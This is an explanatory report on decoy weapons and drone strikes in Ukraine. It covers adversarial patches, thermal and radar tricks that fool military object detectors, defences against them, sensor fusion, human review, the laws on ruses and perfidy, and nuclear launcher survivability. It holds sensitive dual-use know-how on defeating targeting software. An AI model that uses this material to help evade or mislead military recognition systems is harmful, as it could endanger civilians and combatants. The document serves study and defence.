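| Lancet, $35,000 | Plywood howitzer, $550 | $34,450 |
| Lancet, $25,000 | Heated dummy, $3,000 | $22,000 |
| Lancet, $25,000 | Inflatable, $18,000 | $7,000 |
| FPV drone, $400 | Plywood howitzer, $550 | –$150 |
| FPV drone, $400 | Heated dummy, $3,000 | –$2,600 |

Every decoy in the table costs less than a Lancet, and some can draw more than one. One maker says that his plywood howitzer survived 14 Lancets with repairs using tape and screws. If so, it used up $490,000 worth of drones. But all the decoys cost more than the cheapest FPV drone. Adding a heater makes a dummy more realistic but increases that loss, although a drone that can detect the heat also costs more. An FPV drone with a thermal camera cost about $2,500 in 2024, which is $500 less than the heated dummy.

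The calculation can also include the chance of destroying the site from which the weapon was launched. If the FPV drone came from a site with ten more like it, together worth $4,000, the plywood howitzer breaks even when Ukraine has a 4% chance of destroying the site, because $150 is about 4% of $4,000. The heated dummy needs a 65% chance, or only about 7% if the site also holds a $35,000 Lancet. These chances may be hard to achieve, because a drone can take an indirect route and reveals less about its origin than a gun does. A ship that fires a Kalibr may be out of reach, but the missile costs $1 million to $6.5 million, so the wooden HIMARS is worthwhile even without a chance of hitting the ship.

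The same reversal is happening in the air. About half of the drones in Russia's large attacks are unarmed imitations, which cost less than $10,000 each and look like armed drones on radar. Russia has also mounted dummy missiles on some of its Shahed attack drones to attract more interceptors, according to Censor.NET's *Russians mount missile decoys on Shahed drones to mislead Ukraine’s air defense*. These decoys were very profitable when Ukraine fired missiles costing several hundred thousand dollars or more at them. Ukraine now also has the Sting, a $2,500 interceptor drone. If a Sting shoots down an imitation that cost more than that, Russia loses money unless the imitation distracted the defenders from an armed drone.

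Money spent on weapons also matters less than the losses a decoy prevents. Kostiukov says the real gun and its crew are what matter, and the formula ignores them. If a launcher is worth $2 million, a decoy that lowers its chance of destruction by one percentage point saves $20,000 on average, which is more than any decoy in the table costs. Decoy makers tend to claim a much larger benefit. Ukrainska Pravda's anonymous source said that every dummy Patriot destroyed meant a real one spared, which would be true only if the Russians would otherwise have found and hit the real one with the same missile.

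## Software defences against patches

The most obvious change a drone operator can make to recognition software is to retrain it. One specialist expected retraining to defeat the stripes on Russian trucks. The operator can also erase suspicious parts of an image before running the detector, compare the outputs of different models, or use a method with a mathematical guarantee.

Most defences work well against patches that were not designed to beat them. An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker knows the defence and computes a patch to beat both it and the detector. A launcher crew would seldom have this knowledge, but testing against adaptive attacks shows how much a defence depends on secrecy.

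### DARPA's search for a general defence

In 2019, DARPA announced a programme on this problem, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA cited the altered stop sign that a model classified as a speed limit sign, and said that existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance (DARPA, 2019). GARD aimed to explain why models can be fooled, find defences against broad classes of attack and test them in realistic scenarios.

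The public results are mostly tools for testing. DARPA's *GARD* page lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a code library for attacking and defending models, a collection of photographs of printed patches, and sample defences for training researchers. Armory lets researchers run the same attacks against different defences and then change the scenario (DARPA, 2021). In March 2024 DARPA transferred defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). None of the four listed items is a general defence, and *IPG* (2025), a paper on generating patches for training, still calls comprehensive protection an elusive goal.

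SABER, the later programme that attacks battlefield systems to test them, should also give the Pentagon a lasting way to run such tests. DARPA will try it on systems that could enter service within one to three years. The programme covers recognition models, such as detectors, but not language models, according to DARPA's answers to bidders.

### Training on patched images

Where ordinary training lowers a detector's average error, adversarial training lowers the error on images that an attacker has made as difficult as possible:

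$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_{\theta}$ is the detector with weights $\theta$, $x$ is a training image, and $y$ is the correct list of boxes and labels. The attacker chooses the change $\delta$, within set limits, to make the error $L$ as large as possible. The defender chooses the weights that keep this worst-case error low on average.

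Each training step therefore needs a fresh attack. *IPG* describes making a new patch every time as impractical for detectors, because a patch can go in so many places. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs less computation. The algorithm places a square at random on an object, divides it into 64 parts and changes only the half where changes raise the error most. It also adds a very faint pattern to the whole image. A single calculation gives the adjustments to both the attack and the detector's weights, so training takes about as long as usual. The method adds no extra step when the finished detector runs.

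They tested the method on images of people seen from the ground, with attacks adapted to each defence. The table gives average precision. The patterned clothes appeared in simulated scenes, where the undefended detector scored 86.4% on people without the pattern.

| Defence | No attack | Patch | Patterned clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% |
| NAPGuard (masking) | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% |
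| SAC (masking) | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% |
| Jedi (masking) | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% |
| PBCAT (training) | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% |

The training lowered the score on clean photographs by less than one point and more than doubled the score under attack. However, training on patches without the faint pattern gave only 35.4%, no better than having no defence. This suggests a limit to what the Ukrainians could gain by retraining on striped trucks. The detector would probably learn those stripes, but someone with access to the new model could compute another pattern to fool it.

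### Erasing a suspected patch

Masking cleans the detector's input without changing the detector. Some methods look for unusually sharp or disorderly detail. Others use a second model trained on examples, like Van Etten's patch finder, or a generative model that marks areas unlike ordinary images. The software then blacks out or smooths the suspicious area and runs the detector on the resulting image.

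Erasing the patch can work against a 2 m square on the roof of a 12 m launcher, because the patch covers only a ninth of the roof and most of the truck stays visible. If a computed pattern covers the whole vehicle, erasing it also erases the launcher, although the launcher-shaped hole left in the image should draw the operator's attention.

In Zheng and colleagues' tests of person detection, patches lowered average precision to 31% across 11 detectors. NutNet, a defence that uses a generative model, raised average precision to 77% and took 71 milliseconds per image. PAD, which compares parts of the image by their information content and how well they compress, reached 76% but took about 30 seconds per image. With video at 30 frames a second, NutNet could check about one frame in two, and PAD about one in 900.

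Masking can also make a detector miss real objects. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, PAD often found the patch but also flagged people as patches and erased them.

Adaptive attacks easily got past SAC, but PAD resisted them fairly well. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its complexity, which makes it hard to calculate how to improve a patch against it. This difficulty is weak reassurance, because a better method of calculation may reduce it, as one did for Shrestha and colleagues with one of their segmentation models.

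In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested PAD on the overhead side-street pictures that Du and colleagues had used. Roof patches lowered the detector's average confidence in the cars to 0.36, and PAD raised it to no more than 0.48. In one picture PAD located only one of two patches. Wang and colleagues suspect that the clutter of building sites makes a smooth patch look normal by comparison. JPEG compression, an older defence that removes fine detail, also did little because these patches have little fine detail.

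### Comparing different models

An operator can run two models at once and have a person check any object that only one of them reports. RAND's shelved models, by contrast, stay in reserve until a theft. Comparing the two running models helps only if a patch that fools one does not fool the other.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, provide figures for comparing a detector with ordinary training to a version with adversarial training, though they were studying something else. They printed computed patterns on shirts and trousers, filmed two people turning round in them, and counted the frames in which each version missed the person.

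| Clothes computed against | Missed by the ordinary version | Missed by the adversarially trained version |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary version | 96.1% | 5.5% |
| The adversarially trained version | 68.0% | 76.6% |
| Both, and a third version | 96.1% | 64.8% |

With the first set of clothes, the two versions disagreed in at least 90% of frames, so comparing them would have exposed the trick. With the last set, one version missed the person in 96.1% of frames and the other in 64.8%, so both must have missed the person in at least 60.9% of frames. An attacker who expects a comparison can optimise one pattern against several models, and does not always need the exact models being compared. The last set of clothes also beat seven defences that were not used in its design, including SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard.

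Clothes cover most of a person, so an attacker can use a large pattern. In a digital test by the same team, a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network worked against a standard patch, but an adapted patch one and a half times as wide removed the whole benefit. A pattern painted over an entire launcher may be similarly hard to defend against.

Two models also need about twice the computing power, and every ordinary truck they disagree about is another picture for someone to check.

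### A guarantee against one small patch

A cleverer attack could overturn any of the results so far. Certified defences avoid this by proving that no patch within stated limits can change the model's output. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents one for image classifiers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes it as the best such defence for images with a single label.

Consider a picture of a launcher divided into six rows and six columns of cells. An attacker may fill any square of two by two cells with any colours he likes. The defender has black masks of three by three cells, which can start in column 1, 3 or 4 and in row 1, 3 or 4. That makes nine masks, and one of them always covers the whole patch:

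| Columns the patch fills | Columns of a mask that covers it |
|---|---|
| 1–2 or 2–3 | 1–3 |
| 3–4 or 4–5 | 3–5 |
| 5–6 | 4–6 |

The same holds for rows. In general, a mask must have a width of at least

$$m = p + s - 1$$

where $p$ is the width of the largest patch and $s$ is the largest step from one mask position to the next. Here $2 + 2 - 1 = 3$. A patch three cells wide is the same size as a mask, but it could lie in columns 2 to 4, where no mask would cover all of it. The patch therefore has to be somewhat smaller than the mask.

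The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify the picture under each of the nine masks. If all nine answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one. Keep it in place and add each of the nine masks in turn as a second mask. If all nine new answers match the answer under the first mask alone, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this check, return the most common answer from the first step.

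Suppose the classifier labels the clean picture "launcher" under every possible pair of masks, including the same mask twice. If an attacker then adds a patch, one of the nine masks covers it. The picture under that mask is identical to the clean picture under the same mask, so the classifier still labels it "launcher". The nine masked pictures in the first step therefore cannot all get the same wrong label.

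The second step cannot return a wrong answer either. Whichever first mask is in place, one of the second masks covers the patch and produces "launcher", so the predictions cannot all agree on another label.

That leaves the third step, which could go wrong only if "launcher" were a minority answer. In that case the second step would already have returned "launcher", because the mask that covers the patch produces that answer, and adding any second mask still produces it.

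To check the guarantee for a picture, the researcher has to test every single mask and every pair. With $K$ masks the number of tests is

$$K + \frac{K(K-1)}{2} = \frac{K(K+1)}{2}$$

which is 45 for nine masks and 666 for the 36 that Xiang and colleagues normally use. Everyday use needs fewer tests, because the algorithm stops after the first round if all the answers agree.

On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, the defence lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 84.8% to 83.9%. The guarantee held for 62.1% of pictures against any square patch covering 2% of the image. The defence took 672 milliseconds per picture. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its guarantee held for 44.3% of pictures.

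The defender has to assume a maximum patch size, and the masks may not fully cover a larger patch. Bigger masks cover bigger patches but also hide more of the object. When Xiang and colleagues allowed for a patch a quarter the size of the image, the guarantee held for only 20.5% of pictures. The basic method also assumes a single patch. It can be extended to two, but this multiplies the number of tests. In a sample of 500 pictures, the guarantee held for 45.8% against two patches of 1% each and for 63.2% against one patch of 2%.

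The guarantee also applies only to clean test pictures with known labels. An operator with a new drone picture has neither a clean copy nor the correct label, so he knows how often the guarantee held in testing but not whether it holds for this picture. *MRCert* (2026) aims to extend certification to pictures that already contain a patch.

### Why a detector is harder to protect

Answers under different masks are easy to compare for a classifier, which gives one answer per picture. A detector gives a list of boxes, and these lists will differ even when nobody has attacked the picture, because a mask may cover a real launcher or leave only its cab visible. The software also has to merge repeated detections of the same object without giving the attacker a way to make it discard a correct one.

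*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. It blacks out each side of each line in turn, making 120 pictures. If a line misses the patch, one of that line's two pictures doesn't contain the patch. The software keeps objects that the detector finds in any of the pictures and merges duplicates. It doesn't need an estimate of the patch's size to run, but a researcher must choose a size to calculate the guarantee.

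On two collections of everyday photographs, the guarantee held for 59% and 42% of objects when a patch covering 1% of the image was far from them, but for only 18% and 16% when the patch could lie on them, as a roof patch would. Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures only that a correctly labelled box will overlap some part of the object, however small. It also covers only hiding, so a patch could still create false launchers.

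The method lowered average precision on clean pictures by about one point. Running the detector on 120 extra pictures takes a lot of computation, but Xiang and colleagues cut the time to 40 milliseconds with eight graphics processors and other improvements. That setup might suit a ground station better than a small drone.

The guarantee also reduces performance against ordinary patches. Against one such patch on people, Zheng and colleagues measured an average precision of 32% with no defence, 69% with ObjectSeeker and 87% with NutNet. NutNet has no guarantee, so a new attack could lower its figure much further.

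### The best results on overhead images

Wang and colleagues designed ARMOR for operators who have only a few hundred labelled pictures of the place they watch. They first retrain a detector on those pictures in the normal way. Then they black out everything outside the boxes around the cars and put squares of random pixels on the roofs, changing them at each pass. Finally, they add the original pictures back so that the detector does not learn to report anything that isn't black.

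The training set had 780 pictures from Du and colleagues' side street and a smaller number from the drone flights over the car park. The table gives the detector's average confidence in the cars. The usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.5. The printed patches in the last rows come from an attacker who did not know the defence.

| Scene | Patch on the roof | Normal retraining | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
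| Street | None | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street | Digital, defence unknown to the attacker | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street | Digital, adapted to the defence | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Car park, from a drone | None | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Car park, from a drone | Digital, defence unknown to the attacker | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Car park, from a drone | Digital, adapted to the defence | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Street | Printed | 0.38 | 0.75 |
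| Moving toy cars | None | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars | Printed | 0.23 | 0.59 |

ARMOR changes only the training, so the detector runs as fast as before. Blacking out the background helped most. In the street, random squares alone raised the detector's confidence under the adapted attack from 0.14 to 0.25, and blacking out the background raised it to 0.59.

An average of 0.62 still leaves some cars undetected. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars fell below 0.5. The best of the other adapted attacks that Wang and colleagues tried lowered the average to 0.48. ARMOR also had a weakness in the toy-car tests, where motion blur left it much less confident than a normally retrained detector when there was no patch.

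Confidence scores may also exaggerate the gap between the two detectors. Under the adapted attack in the street, the normally retrained detector had an average confidence of only 0.14, but its average precision was 95%, against 97% for ARMOR. The cars scored low, but still higher than almost everything else in the picture, so an operator could have found most of them by lowering the threshold. That would be harder in a search over varied country, where many more objects could look like vehicles than in 63 test pictures of one street.

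### Dummies have no pattern to remove

These defences deal with patterns that make software err. A wooden HIMARS or an inflatable M270 needs no such pattern, because it has the shape that the detector was trained to detect. If PatchCleanser labelled the wooden copy "launcher" under every pair of masks, it would have correctly recognised the shape without detecting that the object was made of wood.

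An operator could train a model on confirmed dummies, as Maurin expects armies to do, but that works only if the dummy looks different from the real launcher. Defences against patches could also make dummies more effective. ARMOR trains a detector to ignore everything around the vehicle, but people identify fakes partly by checking the surrounding ground, where wheel tracks may be missing.

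## Checking a suspected launcher with several sensors and human review

A defence against patches does not expose a wooden decoy launcher, and a second look through the same camera may not either. The drone operator can examine the spot with a different kind of sensor, wait and look again, or ask a person to decide. Sensor fusion, which combines evidence from different kinds of sensor into one judgment, helps because a decoy that looks right to a camera may be cold or return the wrong radar echo. But sensor fusion takes time, and Iraqi crews in 1991 drove off within minutes of firing.

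### What one launcher gives away

Suppose a detector reports a launcher at the edge of a wood. The vehicle could be a real launcher, a dummy or a fuel lorry, and each check tests for something different.

| Check | What a real launcher may show | What a decoy must imitate | What a printed patch leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | Shape, size, shadow, wheel tracks | All of these, at the camera's resolution | Size, shadow and tracks |
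| Infrared | A warm engine and exhaust, and metal that cools slowly | Heat in the right places at the right times | Engine heat |
| Radar | Strong echoes from metal edges and corners | Echoes of similar strength and layout | Nearly the whole echo |
| Radio signals | Crew traffic or other transmissions | Believable traffic at believable times | All transmissions |
| Repeated observation | Arrivals, departures, a crew at work | Movement and routine | Movement and routine |

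A real launcher does not always show these signs, so a missing sign is weaker evidence of a dummy than it seems. After a day under trees with its engine off, a real launcher may be as cold as a dummy, and a crew that gets its orders by courier sends no radio signals. In the American trial before the Gulf War, crews with both radar and infrared cameras missed a real Scud launcher.

Repeated observation is the hardest check to fool with a dummy, but also the slowest. If an operator waits a day to see whether a suspected launcher moves, a real one may be gone by then.

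### Patterns for a thermal camera

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which depends on a surface's temperature and on its material:

$$j = \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

Here $j$ is the power radiated per square metre, $T$ is the absolute temperature and $\sigma$ is a physical constant. The emissivity $\varepsilon$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the material radiates. A pattern can therefore appear in infrared if its parts differ in temperature or emissivity.

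Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, used temperature. The team, which includes researchers at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, relied on the fact that dark colours warm up more in the sun. Its formula for the temperature of a surface is

$$T_s = \left(\frac{\alpha G}{\varepsilon\sigma} + T_a^4\right)^{1/4}$$

where $G$ is the power of the sunlight per square metre, $\alpha$ is the share that the surface absorbs (about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white), and $T_a$ is the air temperature. With sunlight of 800 watts per square metre, air at 20°C and an emissivity of 0.9, the formula puts a black board at about 110°C and a white one at 47°C. Real boards stay cooler because the formula leaves out cooling by the air, but the black one will still be warmer.

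The researchers photographed printed colour charts with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, and trained a small network to predict the infrared brightness of each colour. This let them compute one printed pattern to fool a detector in both kinds of image. In digital tests on YOLOv5, the pattern hid 69.2% of vehicles in visible light and 73.8% in infrared, compared with 41.3% and 20.7% for a pattern computed without the infrared prediction. The large drop in visible light is odd, since the ordinary camera records the same printed colours either way.

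Long and colleagues also put 1.2 m boards on car roofs and filmed them from drones. They report that the boards worked from 10 m to about 90 or 100 m, whereas RAND's patches stopped working above about 30 m. But the evidence from the flights is mainly sample pictures and a table of working ranges, and they don't report how many frames the detector missed the car in. Another table, labelled as a real-world comparison, gives success rates of 71.5% and 75.6%, but both figures also appear among the digital results. The flights suggest that one board can affect both kinds of camera by day, but they don't show how reliably.

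The formula also implies that the method fails at night, because without sunlight $G$ is zero and every colour settles at air temperature. Long and colleagues point out that solar radiation is present in both sunny and cloudy weather, but an operator needs the thermal camera most after dark. A board on the roof also does not cool the engine, even by day.

*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses emissivity instead. Polished aluminium has an emissivity of about 0.15 and industrial ceramic about 0.90, so aluminium radiates about a sixth as much at the same temperature. This ratio is the same on hot and cold days because $T^4$ cancels out. In simulation, patches made from such materials hid 64% to 82% of vehicles in one collection of drone images, depending on the detector, while random patches hid 2% to 11%. In simulated scenes that included snow, desert and a city at night, the patches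 hid 54% to 59% of vehicles.

Nobody built these patches. A surface that radiates little infrared also reflects a lot of it, so some of the infrared coming from an aluminium panel on a roof would be reflected from the sky. Huang and colleagues assume that the panel's own radiation dominates, which may not hold for bare metal under a changing sky. They also did not retest Long and colleagues' patch for their comparison, but used the scores Long and colleagues had published.

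*AdvDyn* (2026) argues that static infrared patterns work poorly in open-world conditions, and proposes a surface whose emissivity changes to suit the scene. The highest physical success rate comes from *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), which reports that cold patches with smooth shapes hid pedestrians from infrared detectors 92.59% of the time in real-world experiments. A launcher that has just driven is much larger than a person and has a hot engine, so this figure is weak evidence about vehicles.

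### Radar and bright reflectors

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes collected along the sensor's path, and works at night and through cloud. Printed ink hardly affects the image. Changing it requires changing the echoes, usually with a corner reflector, which consists of three metal plates at right angles that send the radar pulse back towards its source.

RAND's Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors in simulation. They trained a detector to find ten types of military vehicle in radar images and added the echo of a reflector one foot (30 cm) wide. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over the vehicle types.

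| Radar images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors placed at random in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| The same, after retraining the detector | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide a vehicle, because retraining the detector removes the effect and an operator who sees the bright spot can send a drone with a camera there. The second reason is stronger, since the retrained detector was tested against only one size of reflector in one position. The researchers did not test larger reflectors, which they expected could hide everything around them.

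Reflectors placed at computed positions may be harder to train against. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) searched for places on and around a vehicle where reflectors would mislead a classifier from many directions, since a crew would not know where the radar was. When the researchers had full knowledge of the classifier, four reflectors fooled it 69.1% of the time. This was also a simulation, and they write that nobody has yet validated such an attack in flight. Fooling a classifier means only that it gives the wrong label, so a launcher labeled as a tank is still a target.

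Reflectors are more useful on a dummy, because wood and fabric do not return a strong echo. A one-foot reflector can have a radar cross-section, the standard measure of echo strength, of 500 m². But each reflector appears as a bright point, and a radar with fine enough resolution would show that the points do not form the outline of a launcher.

Unlike a reflector, a transmitter can record a radar pulse and send back an altered copy, which adds false objects or noise to the image. This could deceive people as well as software, but Zhang and colleagues note that it requires tracking the radar very accurately. They treat it as a general weakness of radar that predates the use of AI to read the images.

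### What the radio tests covered

The RAND team also tested radio intelligence, but only speech, leaving out radar and other electronic emissions partly to keep the report unclassified. An army that intercepts a call may want software to identify the speaker, so the researchers altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and measured how often a program still named the right person.

| Change to the recording | Speaker identified |
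|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Ordinary static disrupted the speaker-identification program more than the computed noise did, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers had computed the noise to fool a program that turns speech into text. The more useful finding is that background noise ruined the effect of the computed recordings when the researchers played them into a microphone and sent them by radio. Patches that work on a screen often lose their effect in the same way in the desert.

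Radio signals can support a detection, but a launcher crew can choose to stay silent, so a lack of signals can't rule out a launcher. If a decoy transmits, its calls have to fit what the enemy already knows about the unit. A false call that nobody answers, or that comes from a place with no vehicle tracks, may attract suspicion.

### How to combine the answers

Zhang and colleagues argue that fusion should defeat most adversarial attacks because each attack works on one kind of sensor. A printed patch does not fool radar, for example. The general point holds, although Long and colleagues' board is a partial exception because it affects two kinds of camera.

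The simplest method is a majority vote among the sensors. The RAND report illustrates how this can fail with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of the woman at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too.

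The car did not use majority voting, so the accident illustrates the danger but does not test the method. The RAND team ran no fusion experiment of its own, but it recommends that the software keep a record of each object, match new detections to it by position and revise the label as evidence arrives. If the detector called a vehicle a lorry, then a launcher, then a lorry again, the software would still treat it as one vehicle and keep a history of its labels.

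Fusion can also create a new weakness. Some detectors merge visible and infrared images inside one network, which relies on an object being in the same place in both. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*. Their program cuts a vehicle out of the infrared image, fills the gap and pastes the vehicle back slightly to one side, while a camouflaged patch covers part of it in the visible image. The network then compares the vehicle in one image with empty ground in the other.

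The shift is made in the image file, so a launcher crew could not make it. Zhu and colleagues compare it to the mismatch that occurs when the two cameras record a moving vehicle at slightly different moments. An operator could reduce the risk by running a separate detector on each image and comparing the results, allowing for some error in the positions.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an operator has 1,000 suspected launchers, 250 real and 750 decoys. A camera check accepts 90% of the real ones and 80% of the decoys. That leaves 225 real launchers and 600 decoys, so the chance that an accepted candidate is real is only 27%, up from 25% before the check.

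A heat check accepts 80% of real launchers and 20% of decoys. If its errors are independent of the camera's, 180 real launchers and 120 decoys pass both checks, and the chance rises to 60%. The same calculation works with odds:

$$\frac{\text{real}}{\text{decoy}} = \frac{0.25}{0.75} \times \frac{0.90}{0.80} \times \frac{0.80}{0.20} = 1.5$$

Each check an object passes multiplies the odds that it is a real launcher by the share of real launchers the check accepts, divided by the share of decoys it accepts. The camera multiplies the odds by 1.125 and the heat check by 4. A check that accepts almost everything barely changes the odds, even if it rarely misses a real launcher.

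The drawback is that 70 of the 250 real launchers, or 28%, fail at least one check. The next table adds two problems and a third check, by radar, which also accepts 80% of real launchers and 20% of decoys.

| Checks that a candidate has to pass | Real launchers left | Decoys left | Chance of being real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 750 | 25% |
| Camera | 225 | 600 | 27% |
| Camera and heat | 180 | 120 | 60% |
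| Camera and heat, with every decoy heated | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| Camera, heat and radar, errors independent | 144 | 24 | 86% |
| Camera, heat and radar, same decoys pass heat and radar | 144 | 120 | 55% |

In the fourth row, heaters make the heat check accept 80% of decoys too. The check then provides no information, but it still rejects 45 of the real launchers that the camera had accepted. An operator who does not know about the heaters will still believe the 60% figure.

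In the last row, the errors are linked. The radar still accepts only 20% of all decoys, but they are the same ones that passed the heat check, because builders who added a heater also added a reflector. The third check therefore removes 36 real launchers and no decoys, so the chance that a remaining object is a real launcher falls from 60% to 55%. Multiplying the odds as if the errors were independent would have given 86%.

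A majority vote, which accepts any candidate that passes at least two of the three checks, lets through too many decoys. If the errors are independent, it accepts 232 real launchers and 222 decoys. The operator misses only 7% of the real launchers, but barely half of the accepted candidates are real. The vote gives the weak camera check the same weight as each of the other two. It therefore accepts a candidate that passes heat and radar but fails the camera check, which has a 73% chance of being real, and also one that passes the camera and heat checks but fails radar, which has a 27% chance.

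How sure an operator needs to be depends on what else the candidates might be. If all the others are dummies in empty fields, a cheap drone may be worth sending at 27% confidence. Sending it is much harder to defend if some of them are fuel lorries with drivers.

### What a human reviewer adds

In the scenario that RAND used to frame its tests, people can look at only a small part of the incoming data, so software selects candidates and people confirm them. An enemy with many decoys can use up the reviewers' time until they start to ignore the software. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but the invented example can be used to estimate the reviewers' workload. At three minutes each, the time allowed in Airwars' fictional strike, the 825 candidates that passed the camera check would take about 41 hours to review, while the 300 that passed both the camera and heat checks would take 15.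 Automatic checks therefore help even when a person makes the final decision, as long as they do not discard too many real launchers.

A reviewer improves the odds that a reported launcher is real only if he makes different mistakes from the software. If he approves everything the software flags, decoys included, the odds don't change. If he looks at the same picture as the detector, a good dummy will often deceive both. The aircrews who hunted Iraq's launchers worked without recognition software, yet none of the kills they claimed could be confirmed. Their record shows that human judgment doesn't guarantee a correct identification, but they often worked at night and under fire, so it is a poor measure of how a trained analyst would do at a desk.

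Reviewers do better when they have information the detector lacks. Ukrainian crews who fly over the same ground for months, for example, know whether the tracks beside a vehicle are new. But having the evidence doesn't always change the decision, as when a Russian crew hit the fake F-16 even though the decoy's flaws were visible on camera.

Radar is the sensor that a printed patch affects least, but its images are harder for people to review, and few can check the software's results. Software trained on closely cropped radar images of ten military vehicles has named more than 99% of them correctly, according to research that Zhang and colleagues cite, while an untrained person probably could not tell the vehicles apart. That test was easier than a real search because somebody had already found each vehicle and centred it in the picture. The RAND team's own detector, which had to find the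 vehicles in wider scenes, scored 57% on a stricter measure. Lemeire and colleagues point out that users probably depend on the software because people find these images so hard to read.

Experiments with patches have mostly tested the models without human reviewers, so they can't show how often a reviewer would catch a mistake. An army could find out by mixing images of known decoys with those of suspected launchers and counting how many decoys its analysts approve as real, with and without the software's answer on the screen. The comparison matters because analysts who see a high-confidence label first may look less carefully.

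### The duty to verify, and lawful deception

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If an attacker doubts whether an object that normally has a civilian use is a military target, they must presume it is civilian. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but some of its rules are also customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* lists a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

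These rules protect civilians but don't keep the attacker from wasting a missile on a decoy. A strike on a plywood launcher in an empty field may harm nobody. The rules are meant to prevent mistakes like those of 1991, when aircrews mistook tanker lorries for launchers.

The defender may use decoys and camouflage, which the treaty lists as examples of lawful ruses. The University of Birmingham's *Mistakes, Machines and Misinformation* describes another from the Gulf War, in which Iraqi tanks approached with their turrets pointing backwards and turned them only to attack. This was lawful because a reversed turret is not a recognised sign of surrender. Ruses may also include false electronic and optical signals, as long as they do not lead the enemy to attack civilians by mistake.

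This limit matters for patterns that create false launchers. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, argues that someone who uses such a pattern is himself carrying out an attack if he can reasonably foresee the harm. He would then have to take precautions to protect civilians, such as not using the pattern near a crowded street. The drone operator would still have to check that his system was reliable.

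Perfidy, the forbidden kind of deception, means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by making him believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intention of betraying that belief. The usual example is pretending to surrender in order to shoot. A pattern that stops a detector from reporting a launcher, or makes it report a teddy bear instead, does not falsely signal legal protection. A pattern that makes the software report a Red Cross vehicle is harder to judge.

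Kwik preferred the view that only a person can be deceived, because a machine just runs its program. On that view, the pattern is more clearly perfidy if a human operator sees the label, believes it and calls off a strike. Two years later, he, White and Velenczei argued for a broader reading in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They hold that deliberately making software treat a target as protected, and then exploiting that protection to kill, is already perfidy. Otherwise, the armies whose systems most reliably complied with protected signs would be the easiest to exploit, and they would have a reason to make those systems ignore the signs.

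The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since a false Red Cross label endangers real ambulances whether a person or a program reads it. That reading still requires intent, which may be hard to prove. As Kwik notes in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), people who use such a pattern may see only that the enemy's system does not attack them, and may never learn which label it gave them.

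## Decoys and the survival of nuclear missile launchers

An army that mistakes a plywood launcher for a real one usually wastes a missile. If the real launchers carry nuclear weapons, the army also has to worry about each one it misses, because a single surviving launcher could destroy a city.

A state deters nuclear attack by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike and let it hit back. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike, and an attack on the weapons themselves a counterforce strike. Nearly every nuclear state except the United States has preferred mobile missiles since the 1990s, according to *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020).

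### Why a state fears being tracked

A government that thinks a rival can follow its launchers may feel that it has to use them in a crisis before it loses them. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) draws on three RAND workshops with specialists in AI and nuclear security. It reports that such fears seem to have already changed Russia's plans. Russia had meant to rely on mobile launchers but went back to building large missiles in silos. On their own, those silos would probably not survive an attack, so Russia might have to fire the missiles while it was still under way.

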